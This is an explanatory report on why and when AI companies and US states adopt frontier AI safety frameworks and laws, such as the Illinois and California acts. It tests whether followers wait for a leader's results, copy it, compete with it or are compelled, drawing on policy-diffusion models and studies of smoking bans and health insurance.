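# When follower developers and states adopt AI safety rules, and whether they wait for a leader's results

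## What is being timed, and what counts as a leader's result

Since 2023 a growing number of AI companies and governments have adopted, at different times, rules to keep the most capable AI models from causing severe harm, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon. The first company plan dates from September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one. Laws followed, and on 6 July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker made Illinois the third US state with a safety law for developers of such models, after California and New York. The Illinois law builds on bills from those two states, as Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois.

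Illinois lawmakers may have acted when they did because they had watched California's law at work and liked what they saw. They may have borrowed the text from a state they admired without waiting for evidence that it worked. Or they may have had their own reasons, and would have passed a similar law that summer whatever California did. The same explanations could apply to the twelfth company that published a safety plan. Which one is right matters to anyone who hopes that a pioneer's example will spread. If followers wait for evidence, the pioneer needs to produce some quickly; otherwise, its evidence matters less than its example, its market or its power.

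### Frameworks, pledges and laws

In this report, an AI safety regime is a developer's published safety framework, a joint pledge by several developers, or a law that sets safety duties for developers. The leader is the first developer or government to adopt a given kind of regime, and a follower is one that adopts the same kind later. The same developer or government can lead on one kind of regime and follow on another. Illinois, for example, followed California in requiring developers to publish a safety plan, but it was the first state to require them to hire an outside auditor every year.

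The developers covered here are frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. A frontier safety framework is a company's published plan for testing its most capable models for severe risks and applying safeguards. The company first names the dangers it will look for. METR finds that the most common are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself. For each danger, the company sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it promises stronger protection for the model. OpenAI's framework, for example, sets one threshold at the point where a model can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat.

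The company then tests the model before release, and often during training and after release too. The tests have to draw out the model's full ability, because a weak test would miss the danger. Once a model crosses a threshold, the company must apply two kinds of safeguard. Security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that store its abilities, from theft, and limits on access and use keep customers from using the dangerous abilities. OpenAI requires safeguards to be ready before release for models at its "High" level, and during development as well for models at "Critical", whether or not it plans to release them. In many frameworks, the company also promises to stop if the safeguards fall short. The last element is accountability, meaning who inside or outside the company checks that it follows the plan.

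The twelve frameworks differ in how much of this they contain. All twelve have safeguards on release, some form of oversight and a procedure for updates. Nine have capability thresholds; by METR's count, those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA do not. Nine set conditions for halting a release, eight set conditions for halting development, and only seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities in tests. Companies also rewrite these documents, and Anthropic has since replaced the version that METR counted. Because the frameworks differ, a framework's publication date does not show how much of the leader's regime the company adopted. A follower may have moved quickly because it adopted less demanding rules.

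Joint pledges are looser still. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish frameworks, and four more have joined since. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of published frameworks, lists six signatories without one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, and notes that IBM had only summarised its existing practices. In a newer pledge, the White House accord of September 2026, the heads of six technology companies promised internal monitoring teams, outside audits and a board committee to oversee the reports. The accord is voluntary and nonbinding, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*.

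A law can make the voluntary framework mandatory. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains much the same requirement. The Illinois requirement applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. A developer that breaks its own framework risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation. The company still chooses its own thresholds, but it must follow them, and if it changes them in any important way, it must publish its reasons within 30 days.

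### Four dates

The date a rule was adopted can mean any of four dates. Announcement is the day a company or government makes its intention public. Formal adoption is the day a governor signs a law, or a company publishes its framework or signs a pledge. Entry into effect is the day the duties become binding. First enforcement is the day someone is first penalized under the rule. For a voluntary framework, the nearest equivalent is the first time a test result forces the developer to add a safeguard or delay a model.

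The Illinois law shows how far apart these dates can be, and even its announcement is hard to date. The record for the bill, SB 315, begins on 24 January 2025, but the version introduced that day would have amended a law on predatory lending, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*. That date therefore doesn't mark the start of the AI proposal. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists the AI bill as enrolled, meaning both chambers had passed it, on 29 May 2026. The legislature sent it to the governor on 26 June, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and he signed it ten days later.

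The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that some duties, including the annual audit, start a year later. From the first day, large developers must file a statement with their ownership and contact details and comply with new whistleblower protections. The duty to publish a framework also begins on 1 January 2028. The state agency in charge must give the legislature its first report on safety incidents by 1 January 2029. The first enforcement has no set date because it depends on a violation and, for breaches of a framework, on the state's Attorney General choosing to sue.

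So the first framework duty starts almost 18 months after the signature, and the first official report is due almost 30 months after it. If another state copied the audit rule in the spring of 2027, it would look, judging by the dates, like a follower that had waited most of a year. But it could not have learned anything from the audits, because none would have taken place yet.

A law can also be in effect while its enforcement is on hold. Colorado has a law on automated decisions about people (a different subject from frontier safety) whose main duties begin on 1 January 2027. In April 2026 a federal court temporarily barred the state's Attorney General from enforcing it. The bar covers violations up to two weeks after the court rules on a request for an injunction, and the plaintiffs need not file that request until Colorado has finished writing its rules. The Legal 500's *Automated Decisions*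 (2026) explains that the order leaves the statute in place. The regime's start date would therefore depend on whether a company goes by the statute or by the court's order.

### Three kinds of result

A result is evidence from a regime in operation that the regime was workable without an unbearable burden, that it reduced harm, or that it survived politically. Evidence of the opposite also counts. Gilardi (2012), in *Transnational diffusion*, a survey of how policies spread between countries, reports an example of each of the three from research on other policies.

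With smoking bans, the persuasive evidence was that they were workable. Italy banned smoking in bars and restaurants, and to general surprise the ban caused hardly any trouble. Ticino, a Swiss canton on the Italian border, then became the first in Switzerland to adopt one. A leading Swiss newspaper reasoned, without needing figures on lung disease, that if Italy could manage it, the same thing in Switzerland "should be a piece of cake". With children's health insurance in the United States, the evidence concerned harm. States were more likely to imitate programmes elsewhere that had coincided with a fall in the share of poor children without insurance. With cuts to unemployment benefits in rich countries, political survival mattered too. Gilardi found that right-wing governments responded more to how such cuts had affected other governments at the polls, and left-wing governments more to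 the cuts' policy effects.

That last finding is why the three should be kept separate: followers have different worries, and each will look for evidence about its own. A developer afraid of falling behind might ask only whether the leader still releases models on time and keeps its customers with its framework in force. It could be satisfied on that point within a year or so without knowing whether the framework had made anyone safer.

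A legislator who wants proof of reduced harm must wait much longer. The Illinois General Assembly defined catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If such incidents are rare, a few years under the law without one would be weak evidence that the law had prevented any.

A governor who expects a fight will watch whether the leader's law survives lawsuits and preemption, in which a higher government's law blocks or overrides a lower one's. The outcome can remain unclear for a long time. By late November 2026, the main federal attempts to override state AI laws had been an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes.

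Political news about a law can also arrive before any other news about it. Colorado's first AI act, passed in 2024, was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but the state repealed it and replaced it with a narrower law in May 2026, as described in Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). Because the act never operated, strictly speaking it has no results, and nobody will know from experience whether companies could have complied with it or whether it would have protected anyone. Yet a legislator in another state could still draw a lesson from it about what happens to ambitious AI laws.

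The claim that a follower "waited to see how it worked" is hard to test, because by the time any follower adopts a rule, something will have happened to the leader that could count as a result. The claim can be tested only if it specifies which kind of result the follower was waiting for and when that result became available.

### Policy diffusion and the three explanations

Political scientists study questions like this as policy diffusion, the process by which one body's adoption of a policy changes the chance that another adopts it. Matthews and Boehmke (2026), in *Researchers in the Laboratories of Democracy*, a review of 25 years of work on US states, describe diffusion as demonstrable influence that raises or lowers the odds of another government acting. Gilardi adds that private bodies can influence one another in this way too, so the idea covers AI companies as well as states. He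 also warns against confusing the process with its outcome. Ten governments may adopt similar laws because each reacted to the same shock, and their adoption dates would look very much like those of ten governments copying one another.

There are four usual mechanisms, which researchers have tested on, among other things, the anti-smoking rules of US cities:

- Learning is adopting a policy because one has seen it succeed elsewhere.
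- Imitation, which Gilardi calls emulation, is adopting a policy in order to resemble those who have it, whether or not it has succeeded.
- Competition is adopting a policy, or holding back from it, because of what a rival's choice does to one's own business or economy.
- Coercion is adopting a policy, or giving it up, because a more powerful body requires it.

Gilardi has doubts about including coercion, since it is influence from above rather than between equals, but he keeps it because so much of the literature includes it.

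Three explanations of the timing of AI safety regimes draw on these ideas. In the first, followers wait for the leader's results. This is learning, and it may include free-riding on experiments, in which a follower leaves the burden and risk of a trial to someone else and uses the findings. In the second, followers act before any results exist, through the other three mechanisms: copying, competition and compulsion. The third attributes the timing to domestic causes, such as elections, scandals, legislative calendars and the convictions of whoever holds office. In its pure form, it involves no diffusion. Such research is common. Of the 79 articles that Matthews and Boehmke classified, 30 examined the adoption of policies without measuring influence between governments. The two reviewers call these missed opportunities, since a study that does not measure such influence cannot find it.

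## The case that followers wait for a leader's results

The idea that governments can benefit from one another's experiments is much older than AI. Its best-known statement is from 1932, when US Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis dissented in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann*. He wrote that one strength of a federal system was that a single courageous state, with its citizens' support, could "serve as a laboratory" for new social and economic policies "without risk to the rest of the country".

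Brandeis praised the courageous state that experiments, but his remark that the rest of the country bears no risk also suggests a reason for other states to wait. Strumpf (2002) explains this reason in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?* A government that tries a new policy bears the burden of the trial alone, while every other government can use what it finds. This tempts governments to free-ride on each other's experiments, which raises the question of why any state would go first.

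It is much easier to see why a follower would wait. Suppose a state legislature favours an AI safety law but isn't sure that companies can comply with it or that it will survive in court. If another state has just passed such a law, the legislature can wait a year or two to find out. It can then avoid passing a bad law and still pass a good one later. A developer can reason in the same way about a promise to hold back unsafe models if it fears losing customers. Waiting for results can therefore explain delay even among those who want the rule, and governments that postpone AI laws sometimes give this as their reason.

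### What waiting is worth

An example with invented numbers shows what a follower gains by waiting, and when it should not wait. A state is considering an AI safety law that is equally likely to turn out well or badly. Each period the law is in force is worth +6 to the state if it turns out well and −8 if it turns out badly. There are two periods. After one period under the law, the state knows whether it has turned out well or badly and can repeal it. A second, identical state faces the same choice, and the law would turn out the same way in both.

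A state that adopts at once expects to lose 1 in the first period, the average of +6 and −8. In the second period it keeps a good law and repeals a bad one, so it gets 6 half the time and nothing the other half, which averages 3. The total is 2, and never adopting is worth 0, so a state on its own should adopt.

But waiting is even better if the other state is about to try the law. The waiting state gets nothing in the first period and the same average of 3 in the second, because it adopts the law only if the trial went well.

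| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt at once | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Wait for the other state's trial | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Going first is therefore worth 1 less than waiting. This difference is small and can easily disappear. If delay does harm d by leaving people unprotected in the meantime, waiting is worth only 3 − d, and the state should adopt at once when d exceeds 1. Two legislators who agree on everything in the law could still disagree about when to adopt it, because one expects a serious AI accident soon and the other thinks the danger is years away.

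The state may also be unable to tell how the trial went. The leader's data might be secret, or nothing might have happened that tested the law. Suppose delay does no harm, but the waiting state can read the leader's result only with probability q, though it can always read its own. If it can't read the leader's result, it knows no more in the second period than it did at the start. Adopting then has an expected value of −1, with no later period in which to make up the loss, so the state does nothing and gets 0. Waiting is therefore worth 3q, which is more than the 2 from adopting at once only when q is more than two thirds.

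The two conditions also combine. With a delay cost of 0.5, the state should wait only if 3q − 0.5 is more than 2, so q must exceed five sixths. A follower therefore has to be fairly confident that it will be able to read the leader's result. Followers might want readable results whether or not AI safety regimes produce them.

The example has so far assumed that the other state will adopt, but that state faces the same choice. There are two stable outcomes in which one state adopts and the other waits, and nothing in the example determines which state gets the better role of waiting. If the states can't coordinate, they may end up in what game theorists call a mixed equilibrium, where each adopts with the probability that makes the other indifferent between adopting and waiting. If one state adopts with probability x, waiting is worth 3x to the other, and adopting is worth 2. The two are equal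 when x is 2/3. Each state then waits one time in three, and both wait one time in nine. When both wait, neither learns anything, and a law that either state would have tried on its own goes untried.

More states make the problem worse. With ten identical states, waiting is worth 3 times the chance that at least one of the other nine adopts. For this to equal 2, the chance that none of the nine adopts must be one third, so each state goes first with a probability of only about 11 per cent. The chance that all ten wait is then almost 30 per cent. Because the theory explains waiting so well, it has some trouble explaining why AI safety regimes have had leaders. Something must have made going first worthwhile for them, and the formal models of policy experiments are largely about what that could be.

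### Learning from one's own trial and from other people's

The illustration leaves out ideological differences between governments. Volden, Ting and Carpenter (2008) make these differences central to their model in *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion*, placing governments at different points on a line from left to right. Each government has a current policy and can replace it with an experimental one. Everyone knows where both policies lie on the line and how well the current one works, but no one knows how well the experimental one works. They use the term "valence" for how well a policy works, and assume that all governments want more of it whatever their ideology.

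Anyone can see that an AI law requiring outside audits places a greater burden on companies than one requiring only a published safety plan, and a legislator can dislike it for that reason. But no one can tell from the text whether the audits will uncover anything the companies would have missed.

In the first of two periods, each government either keeps its current policy or tries the new one. A trial reveals the new policy's quality. In the second period, a government that tried the new policy can keep it or return to its old one.

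Volden and colleagues then work through this situation under two assumptions. In the isolated version, a government learns only from its own trial. Wikisum's *Volden, Ting, and Carpenter*, a set of student notes on the article, explains that a government at either extreme chooses the policy closer to its own views, however well or badly it expects that policy to work, so a trial's results would not change its choice. A moderate government would accept a policy slightly too far to the left or right if it worked well enough, and would give up a policy it liked if it worked badly. The moderates are therefore the ones that experiment, and they return to the old policy if the new one disappoints.

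In the learning version, governments can also see the results of each other's trials. A moderate government that would have experimented alone may then prefer to let another government do it. This narrows the range of governments willing to experiment, and some would-be early adopters become followers.

If followers wait for a leader's results, those results should matter most to legislatures that are neither firmly committed to regulating AI nor firmly opposed to it. Committed legislatures will act without waiting for California's results, and opposed ones will not act even if California's law is a clear success. A few early adopters with strong convictions are therefore consistent with the waiting explanation, provided that less committed states hold back. If moderate states adopted before any results were available, that would be evidence against the explanation, because those states had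 the most to gain from the information.

### Similar neighbours and a later central choice

A leader's result is useful only if it helps predict what would happen to the follower. Strumpf models this with two regions and two periods. Each region chooses between a policy with a known payoff and an experimental one. In each region, the experimental policy's payoff is the sum of a lasting part and a part that changes from period to period. The government sees only the sum, so a good result in one period might be luck. The lasting parts are correlated across the two regions, so a trial in one provides information about the other, and a stronger correlation makes the trial more informative.

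In the mixed equilibrium, a closer connection between the regions makes each less likely to experiment, because each can learn more from its neighbour. Strumpf also finds that the total amount of experimenting can fall when the experimental policy becomes more attractive to one region. That region becomes certain to try it, and its neighbour, now sure it can learn from that trial, stops experimenting. An enthusiastic leader could therefore cause its neighbours to delay.

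Increasing the number of governments strengthens free-riding in Strumpf's model, as in the ten-state illustration, but adding a second experimental policy can weaken it. A region then learns more by trying a policy its neighbour isn't trying than by repeating the neighbour's experiment, so both may experiment at once with different policies. When Illinois added yearly outside audits to a law that otherwise resembled California's, it may have been waiting for California's results on the shared parts while running its own experiment on the audits. It may also have been doing neither, and the text of the law isn't enough to tell.

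Callander and Harstad (2013), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, also let governments choose the content of their experiments. In their model, a trial costs k and succeeds with probability p, and success raises the policy's value by 1. A government on its own experiments if p is greater than k. If an identical neighbour is testing the same policy, the government's own trial helps only if it succeeds and the neighbour's fails, which happens with probability p(1 − p). For example, if p = 0.6 and k = 0.4, a government on its own expects to gain 0.6 at a cost of 0.4, so it experiments. With the neighbour's trial under way, it expects to gain only 0.24 at the same cost, so it waits.

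Differences in preference change this calculation. If a neighbour's policy suits a government badly, copying it brings a loss, m, even when the policy works. A successful trial at home then has a second advantage, because the government avoids this loss when both trials succeed, which happens with probability p². The government experiments if p(1 − p) + p²m is at least k. In the numerical example, both governments run their own trials if m is at least 0.44. If m exceeds 1, the loss outweighs the whole benefit of a successful policy, and neither government would copy the other.

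Free-riding is worst between governments that want the same thing. Callander and Harstad find that somewhat similar governments distort their policies to prevent it. Each chooses a policy further from its neighbour's preferences than it otherwise would, so that the neighbour has to do its own experimenting. Both would be better off if they tested the policies they preferred, but neither can commit to that. When two governments are very similar, distorting their policies isn't worthwhile, so one experiments while the other waits.

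This suggests looking for waiting among AI regimes with similar outlooks, such as two states with similar politics and technology industries. It also suggests an innocent explanation for some differences between laws, since a follower may write a noticeably different law after finding that it couldn't learn what it needed from the leader's trial.

Callander and Harstad then add a central government that, once the trials are over, picks one of the tested policies and imposes it on everyone. A government that did not experiment may then have to adopt its neighbour's policy. They compare the result to a tournament in which each government competes to have its own policy chosen.

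The prospect of a central choice makes governments less inclined to free-ride if experiments are unlikely to succeed (p below one half), because a government that does nothing risks having a neighbour's failed policy forced on it. If success is likely, the prospect makes them more inclined to free-ride, because a government may pay for a successful trial and still have to give up its policy. In the example with p = 0.6, the degree of poor fit needed for both governments to experiment rises from 0.44 to 0.53. With p = 0.4 and k = 0.3, it falls from about 0.38 to 0.30.

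US states write their AI laws with a possible federal law in mind, but the tournament describes their position well only if Congress would choose among those laws. If a federal law preempted all of them and put nothing similar in their place, there would be no prize. A state would still bear the burden of going first, with less chance of keeping its rules, so the sensible response would be to wait for a decision from Washington. Evidence about how California's law had worked would not end that wait.

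In an earlier version of the paper, Callander and Harstad's *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (2012), making results easier to use tends to leave all the governments in the model worse off. Easier use has a direct benefit, but it also makes free-riding more tempting, and the governments respond by distorting their experiments further. This distortion tends to outweigh the benefit, so all of them would prefer less transparency. The draft is marked as preliminary, and a model with two governments is a weak basis for advising anyone to keep results secret. Still, it shows how a pioneer's promise to publish everything it learns from an AI safety regime can help followers decide well while also giving them more reason to delay.

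### The evidence that states copy successes

There is some evidence that governments look at each other's experience. Strumpf cites a survey in which state legislators said that they evaluated other states' policies before proposing their own. He also describes a 1931 California trade law that ten other states copied word for word, including two serious typographical errors. The copying shows that legislators can pay close attention to another state's law without asking how well it has worked.

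The standard evidence that a policy's success influences whether other states adopt it comes from children's health insurance. *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (Karch 2024) uses this as its example of learning, describing how state officials in the late 1990s and early 2000s found out from one another how to insure poor children without spending too much. *States as Policy Laboratories* (Volden 2006) studied the changes states made to their programmes from 1998 to 2001.

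Volden used a directed dyad-year analysis, because a list of adoption dates could not have answered the question. The unit is an ordered pair of states in a given year, such as Ohio as a possible copier of Michigan in 1999. Michigan as a possible copier of Ohio is a separate case. For each pair and year, the researcher records whether the first state moved its policy towards the second's, and then tests which features of the pair made such a move more likely. One of those features can be whether the second state's programme was succeeding, measured here by the fall in uninsured poor children that Gilardi describes.

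Volden found strong evidence that states were more likely to copy successful programmes than failing ones. Success mattered more when the change would lower a programme's costs than when it would raise them, and more when a legislature made the change than when an administrative agency did. States also tended to copy others that resembled them in politics, population and budget, not just their neighbours. This fits the models well, since results carry over between similar states.

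Volden's study is good evidence that states learn from each other's results, but its subject was easy to learn about. Many states were running comparable programmes at the same time, and all of them could compare a single relevant number. Volden was also studying changes to existing programmes, and adjusting premiums or eligibility rules is a smaller decision than choosing whether to regulate AI developers at all. Even if his finding is right, the first few AI laws may not be as easy to learn from.

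Volden himself raised a more general doubt two years later, when he, Ting and Carpenter compared the two versions of their model and found that isolated governments could produce much of what scholars had accepted as evidence of diffusion. McCann (2014), in *Innovation Choices and Diffusion Patterns*, describes how these patterns can arise without any state looking at another. Some states adopt earlier than others because they have stronger interest groups pushing for the policy. Adoptions start slowly, speed up and level off in an S-shaped curve because similar problems and the same dramatic events reach many states at about the same time. Neighbouring states adopt together because they face similar pressures.

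The warning applies fully to AI, where news of a new kind of model or a frightening incident reaches every government and developer within days. Neither a one-year gap between the first and second AI laws nor a cluster of laws afterward proves anything about learning.

Adam (2016), in *Simulating policy diffusion through learning*, checked the warning with a computer simulation. In it, 49 imaginary states on a grid each chose between two policies, one better than the other, at ten successive points in time. In one scenario the states learned only from their own experience, and in the other they relied mainly on their neighbours'. The simulation confirmed that clusters of adoption can mislead a researcher into seeing diffusion where there is none. Adam suggests looking instead for governments that reverse their own policy while the same people remain in power, as when Bavaria's conservative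 government introduced university tuition fees and later abolished them. In the simulation, such reversals were typical of states that learned from others. A real government can also reverse a policy for other reasons, such as an unpopular fee, so researchers still need to check what the government had seen elsewhere.

Volden's study of health insurance withstands this objection better than most. It tested whether success made copying more likely, which McCann lists among the signs that isolated governments would not produce. Learning requires fewer coincidences than another possible explanation, that successful states had chosen policies suited to their circumstances and similar states later chose the same policies for the same reasons. The broader literature offers weaker support for learning, which Gilardi (2010) called "a particularly elusive hypothesis" in a review of research on why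 policies spread.

### Countries that act together

Climate policy seems to count against free-riding altogether. In *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, Melnick (2025) uses records of climate laws in 199 countries and the European Union from 1990 to 2024 to show that a country was more likely to pass a climate law in the year after other countries had passed more of them. Under the usual theory, a country should do less when others do more, because it gains from their emissions cuts whether or not it makes any itself. Melnick also compared the strictness of policies in 40 countries on an index from 0 to 6. A one-point rise in the other countries' average went with a 0.86-point rise in a country's own score the next year. He allowed for each country's fixed characteristics and for its own trend over time.

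He presents these as correlations and does not claim that one country's law caused another's. A shared influence, such as falling solar panel prices, could have affected all the countries. Even so, it is hard to conclude from the figures that countries are mostly leaving the work to others.

This is less damaging to the waiting explanation than it seems, because the two theories describe different kinds of free-riding. In the climate theory, the follower can benefit from the leader's cleaner air indefinitely. In the waiting explanation, the follower wants information from the leader's experiment and acts once the results are good. Its policy should then move in the same direction as the leader's, only later, which would produce a positive correlation over decades. A strong correlation after only one year is harder to explain this way, since few climate laws will have shown much of a result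 by then.

Melnick has his own explanation for that speed. In his model, when a country adopts a climate policy, others take the adoption as a sign that the country expects a green economy to pay, so they become more optimistic and act too. The followers learn from the leader's decision and don't need to see how the policy turned out. If AI safety regimes spread this way, followers would act soon after the leader adopted one, well before there were any results.

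AI may also involve the free-riding described in the climate theory. If California's law leads a developer to add safeguards to a model, people in other states who use the same model probably benefit. A legislature elsewhere might conclude that its residents are already protected and that it needs no law of its own. California's success would then give that legislature less reason to act, while giving more reason to a government that had been waiting for information.

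### The dates that would support this explanation

If followers wait for results, the timing of their adoptions should depend much more on when a result is published than on when the leader adopted the regime. Suppose a leader passes a law and the first informative report on it appears two years later. Few uncommitted governments should adopt a similar law during those two years, and the rate of adoption should change after the report comes out. Followers that adopt in the first few months must have had some other reason, or must have been watching for a result that arrives quickly, such as whether voters punished the governor. Karch notes that lawmakers also copy what they think will help them win re-election. A researcher who allows for that has to name the political result in advance.

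The direction of the change matters as much as its timing. If followers wait for a leader's results, they should adopt its rules more often after a success and less often after a failure. Failures are the better test, because a popular kind of law can spread for many reasons, and adoptions after a success might have happened anyway. If followers kept adopting the same rules at the same pace after a leader's regime visibly failed, it would be hard to argue that they had been waiting to see how it worked.

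The formal models also predict that moderate governments will react to results more than strongly committed ones, and that followers will react most to leaders that resemble them. McCann draws two further predictions from Volden and colleagues. An undecided state should become more likely to adopt a policy the longer other moderate states keep it, since keeping it suggests that they are satisfied. Governments that abandon a policy should also be similar to one another, whereas a common shock would make dissimilar governments drop it at the same time.

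An AI developer would fit this pattern if it published a safety framework after a rival had shown that it could delay a model, or add a costly safeguard, without losing its place in the market. A company that published its framework a few weeks after its rival did, before either had a model near a threshold, would not fit.

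## The case that followers copy, compete or are compelled before results are in

A company that publishes a safety framework a few weeks after its rival can't yet know whether the rival's framework works, but it may still be responding to the rival. It may want to look equally responsible, fear that customers and researchers will prefer the other company, or expect a law and hope to influence it. Governments can have similar motives. None of these motives depends on results, so adoption could spread quickly while the leader's rules are still untested.

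### How smoking rules spread among US cities

Researchers have tried to separate these motives from learning by studying smoking rules, which have been adopted far more often than AI rules. In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, Shipan and Volden (2008) tracked when each of the 675 largest US cities adopted limits on smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, and young people's access to cigarettes between 1975 and 2000. They compare learning to avoiding a hot burner after seeing someone else get burned, and imitation to jumping off the garage roof because an older brother did.

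Shipan and Volden recorded whether each city adopted each kind of rule in each year. Once a city had adopted a rule, they dropped that city from the data for that rule. A city without a given rule had, on average, a 1.5 per cent chance of adopting it in any year. Shipan and Volden then tested how this chance varied with what other governments had done. They controlled for the city's size, income and education, the state's smoking rate and tobacco farming, and the year, because similar cities may act alike without influencing each other.

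They measured learning by the share of the state's population living in cities that already had the rule. For imitation, they checked whether the nearest larger city in the same state had adopted the rule, since smaller cities often want to resemble bigger ones. They measured competition by dividing the population of cities within ten miles that lacked the rule by the city's own population. If a town and a neighbouring city five times its size both allow smoking in restaurants, the town scores 5 and the city 0.2. The town's higher score reflects that it has more to lose if its diners go next door.

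The two measures of coercion were whether the state had its own law on the subject and whether state law preempted local rules. Both should make a city less likely to act, because a state law makes a local rule less necessary and preemption makes it almost useless.

The table shows how each pressure changed a city's odds of adopting a rule in a given year. When the chance of adoption is this low, odds and chances are almost the same, so a 49 per cent increase in the odds raises a 1.5 per cent chance to about 2.2 per cent. The first results column gives the effects Shipan and Volden report, and the other two give effects calculated in the same way from their published coefficients.

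| Pressure | Tested alone | Tested together | Together, measured two years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning: rule covers 10 percentage points more of the state's population | +49% | +38% | +28% |
| Imitation: nearest bigger city has the rule | about three times as high | +58% | +28% |
| Competition: one standard deviation more people nearby without the rule | −33% | −26% | −21% |
| Coercion: state has its own law | −26% | −29% | −34% |
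| Coercion: state law preempts local rules | −94% | −94% | −94% |

All four mechanisms still had an effect when tested together, but imitation looked much weaker. Much of the apparent copying of the nearest bigger city was a response to cities across the state. Imitation's effect also faded fastest. When Shipan and Volden used conditions from two years earlier, imitation's coefficient fell by nearly half and was barely distinguishable from zero, while those for learning and competition fell by less than a quarter. They had expected this, because a city that wants to resemble a leader will do so promptly or find something else to copy.

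Small cities responded more strongly to most of these pressures. If its nearest bigger neighbour had a rule, a city of 50,000 people had 59 per cent higher odds of adopting it, while a city of 500,000 had 34 per cent higher odds. The effect disappeared at about 1.2 million people. Fear of losing business to a neighbour of equal size stopped having an effect at about 147,000. Large cities responded more to the spread of a rule across the state. Each extra percentage point of the state's population covered by a rule raised the odds of adoption by 4.7 per cent for a city of 500,000 and by 3.2 per cent for a city of 50,000. Shipan and Volden attribute this to larger and more professional city governments, which are better able to study what others have done. City size made no clear difference to the effect of coercion.

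### Following adoptions or following successes

The learning measure does not capture whether any city's rule worked. Shipan and Volden acknowledge this and call it an "opportunity to learn". Success was hard to measure city by city, and they reasoned that others can learn more when there are more trials affecting more people. They also argue that the measure suits smoking rules because the rules turned out well. Cities seldom repealed them, and public health studies found that such rules could reduce smoking without hurting restaurants' business. With limited evidence of success, they write, it would have been harder to tell what cities were learning.

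For *Problems (and solutions) in the measurement of policy diffusion mechanisms*, Maggetti and Gilardi (2016) reviewed 114 articles and found that researchers used the same measures for different mechanisms and different measures for the same one. They argue that a valid measure of learning must include how well the policy did elsewhere, and that the number of earlier adopters is a better measure of imitation, because each new adoption can make a policy look more normal. They describe this as a shift in the burden of proof. The first government to adopt a radical policy has to justify it, but once the policy is widely accepted, opponents have to explain why their government should be different.

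By that standard, the smoking study shows that cities responded to other cities' adoptions, but not that they waited for good results. A city that copied its neighbours' new laws the following January would have counted as a learner. Since the rules rarely failed, the data can't show whether failures would have discouraged other cities. If cities had been waiting for results, laws at least two years old should have predicted adoption better than a measure that also included newer laws. They predicted it slightly worse, which is only weak evidence that cities weren't waiting, because the two measures overlap heavily.

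Some of the effect labelled learning could therefore be conformity. If so, even more of the spread of smoking rules happened without anyone checking results, which strengthens the case that AI safety rules could spread the same way.

### The Brussels effect through products

The European Union can change what companies and governments do outside its borders without showing them that its rules work. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) applied the idea to the EU's AI Act when it was still a proposal. The draft banned a few uses of AI and required developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to show that the systems met standards before selling them.

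The first route, which Siegmann and Anderljung call the *de facto* effect, is through companies' products. A strict EU rule spreads this way if a multinational company stays in the European market and sells the compliant product everywhere, instead of making a separate version for the rest of the world.

Siegmann and Anderljung name five conditions that make this more likely:

- The EU market is large, both in itself and compared with the company's other markets, and a few multinational companies dominate the industry.
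- The EU's rule is stricter than other countries' rules, at least in some respects.
- The EU has the expertise to write a workable rule and the power to punish companies that break it.
- Customers and suppliers don't abandon the product because compliance makes it dearer or worse.
- Making two versions costs more than selling the compliant one everywhere.

The last condition depends on how early in development the two versions have to diverge. Much of the cost of a new medical device comes from studies to show that it is safe and effective, and a change that meant repeating them would be very expensive. Makers therefore tend to sell one device worldwide. But a company that has to tell users they are talking to a chatbot can look up where each user is and show the notice only in Europe.

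General-purpose models fall between the two. If a company has to change how it trains the model to comply, making two versions would be costly. If it can comply by filtering the model's answers or adding some training at the end, it can more easily limit the change to Europe. In 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung thought this was an open empirical question.

None of the five conditions requires evidence that the rule reduces harm. A company that sells one version worldwide will have that version ready by the date the EU duty begins, so its safeguards could reach other continents before any regulator has evaluated them.

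### The Brussels effect through other countries' laws

In the second route, the *de jure* effect, other governments write similar rules into their own laws. Siegmann and Anderljung describe four ways this can happen.

A government may copy the EU's text because it thinks the text will serve its own goals. This is more likely when the problem is already on its agenda, when the EU has acted first and when the EU promotes its version abroad. The EU can also spread its rules through international negotiations and standards bodies, where its influence matters most. Companies that already meet EU rules everywhere also have a reason to ask other governments to impose those rules on domestic competitors. This lobbying is easier to organise in a concentrated industry.

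Finally, the EU can attach conditions to trade or access. Its data protection law, the GDPR, lets personal data move freely to countries whose protections the EU considers similar enough. Siegmann and Anderljung thought this kind of pressure was implausible for the AI Act as drafted.

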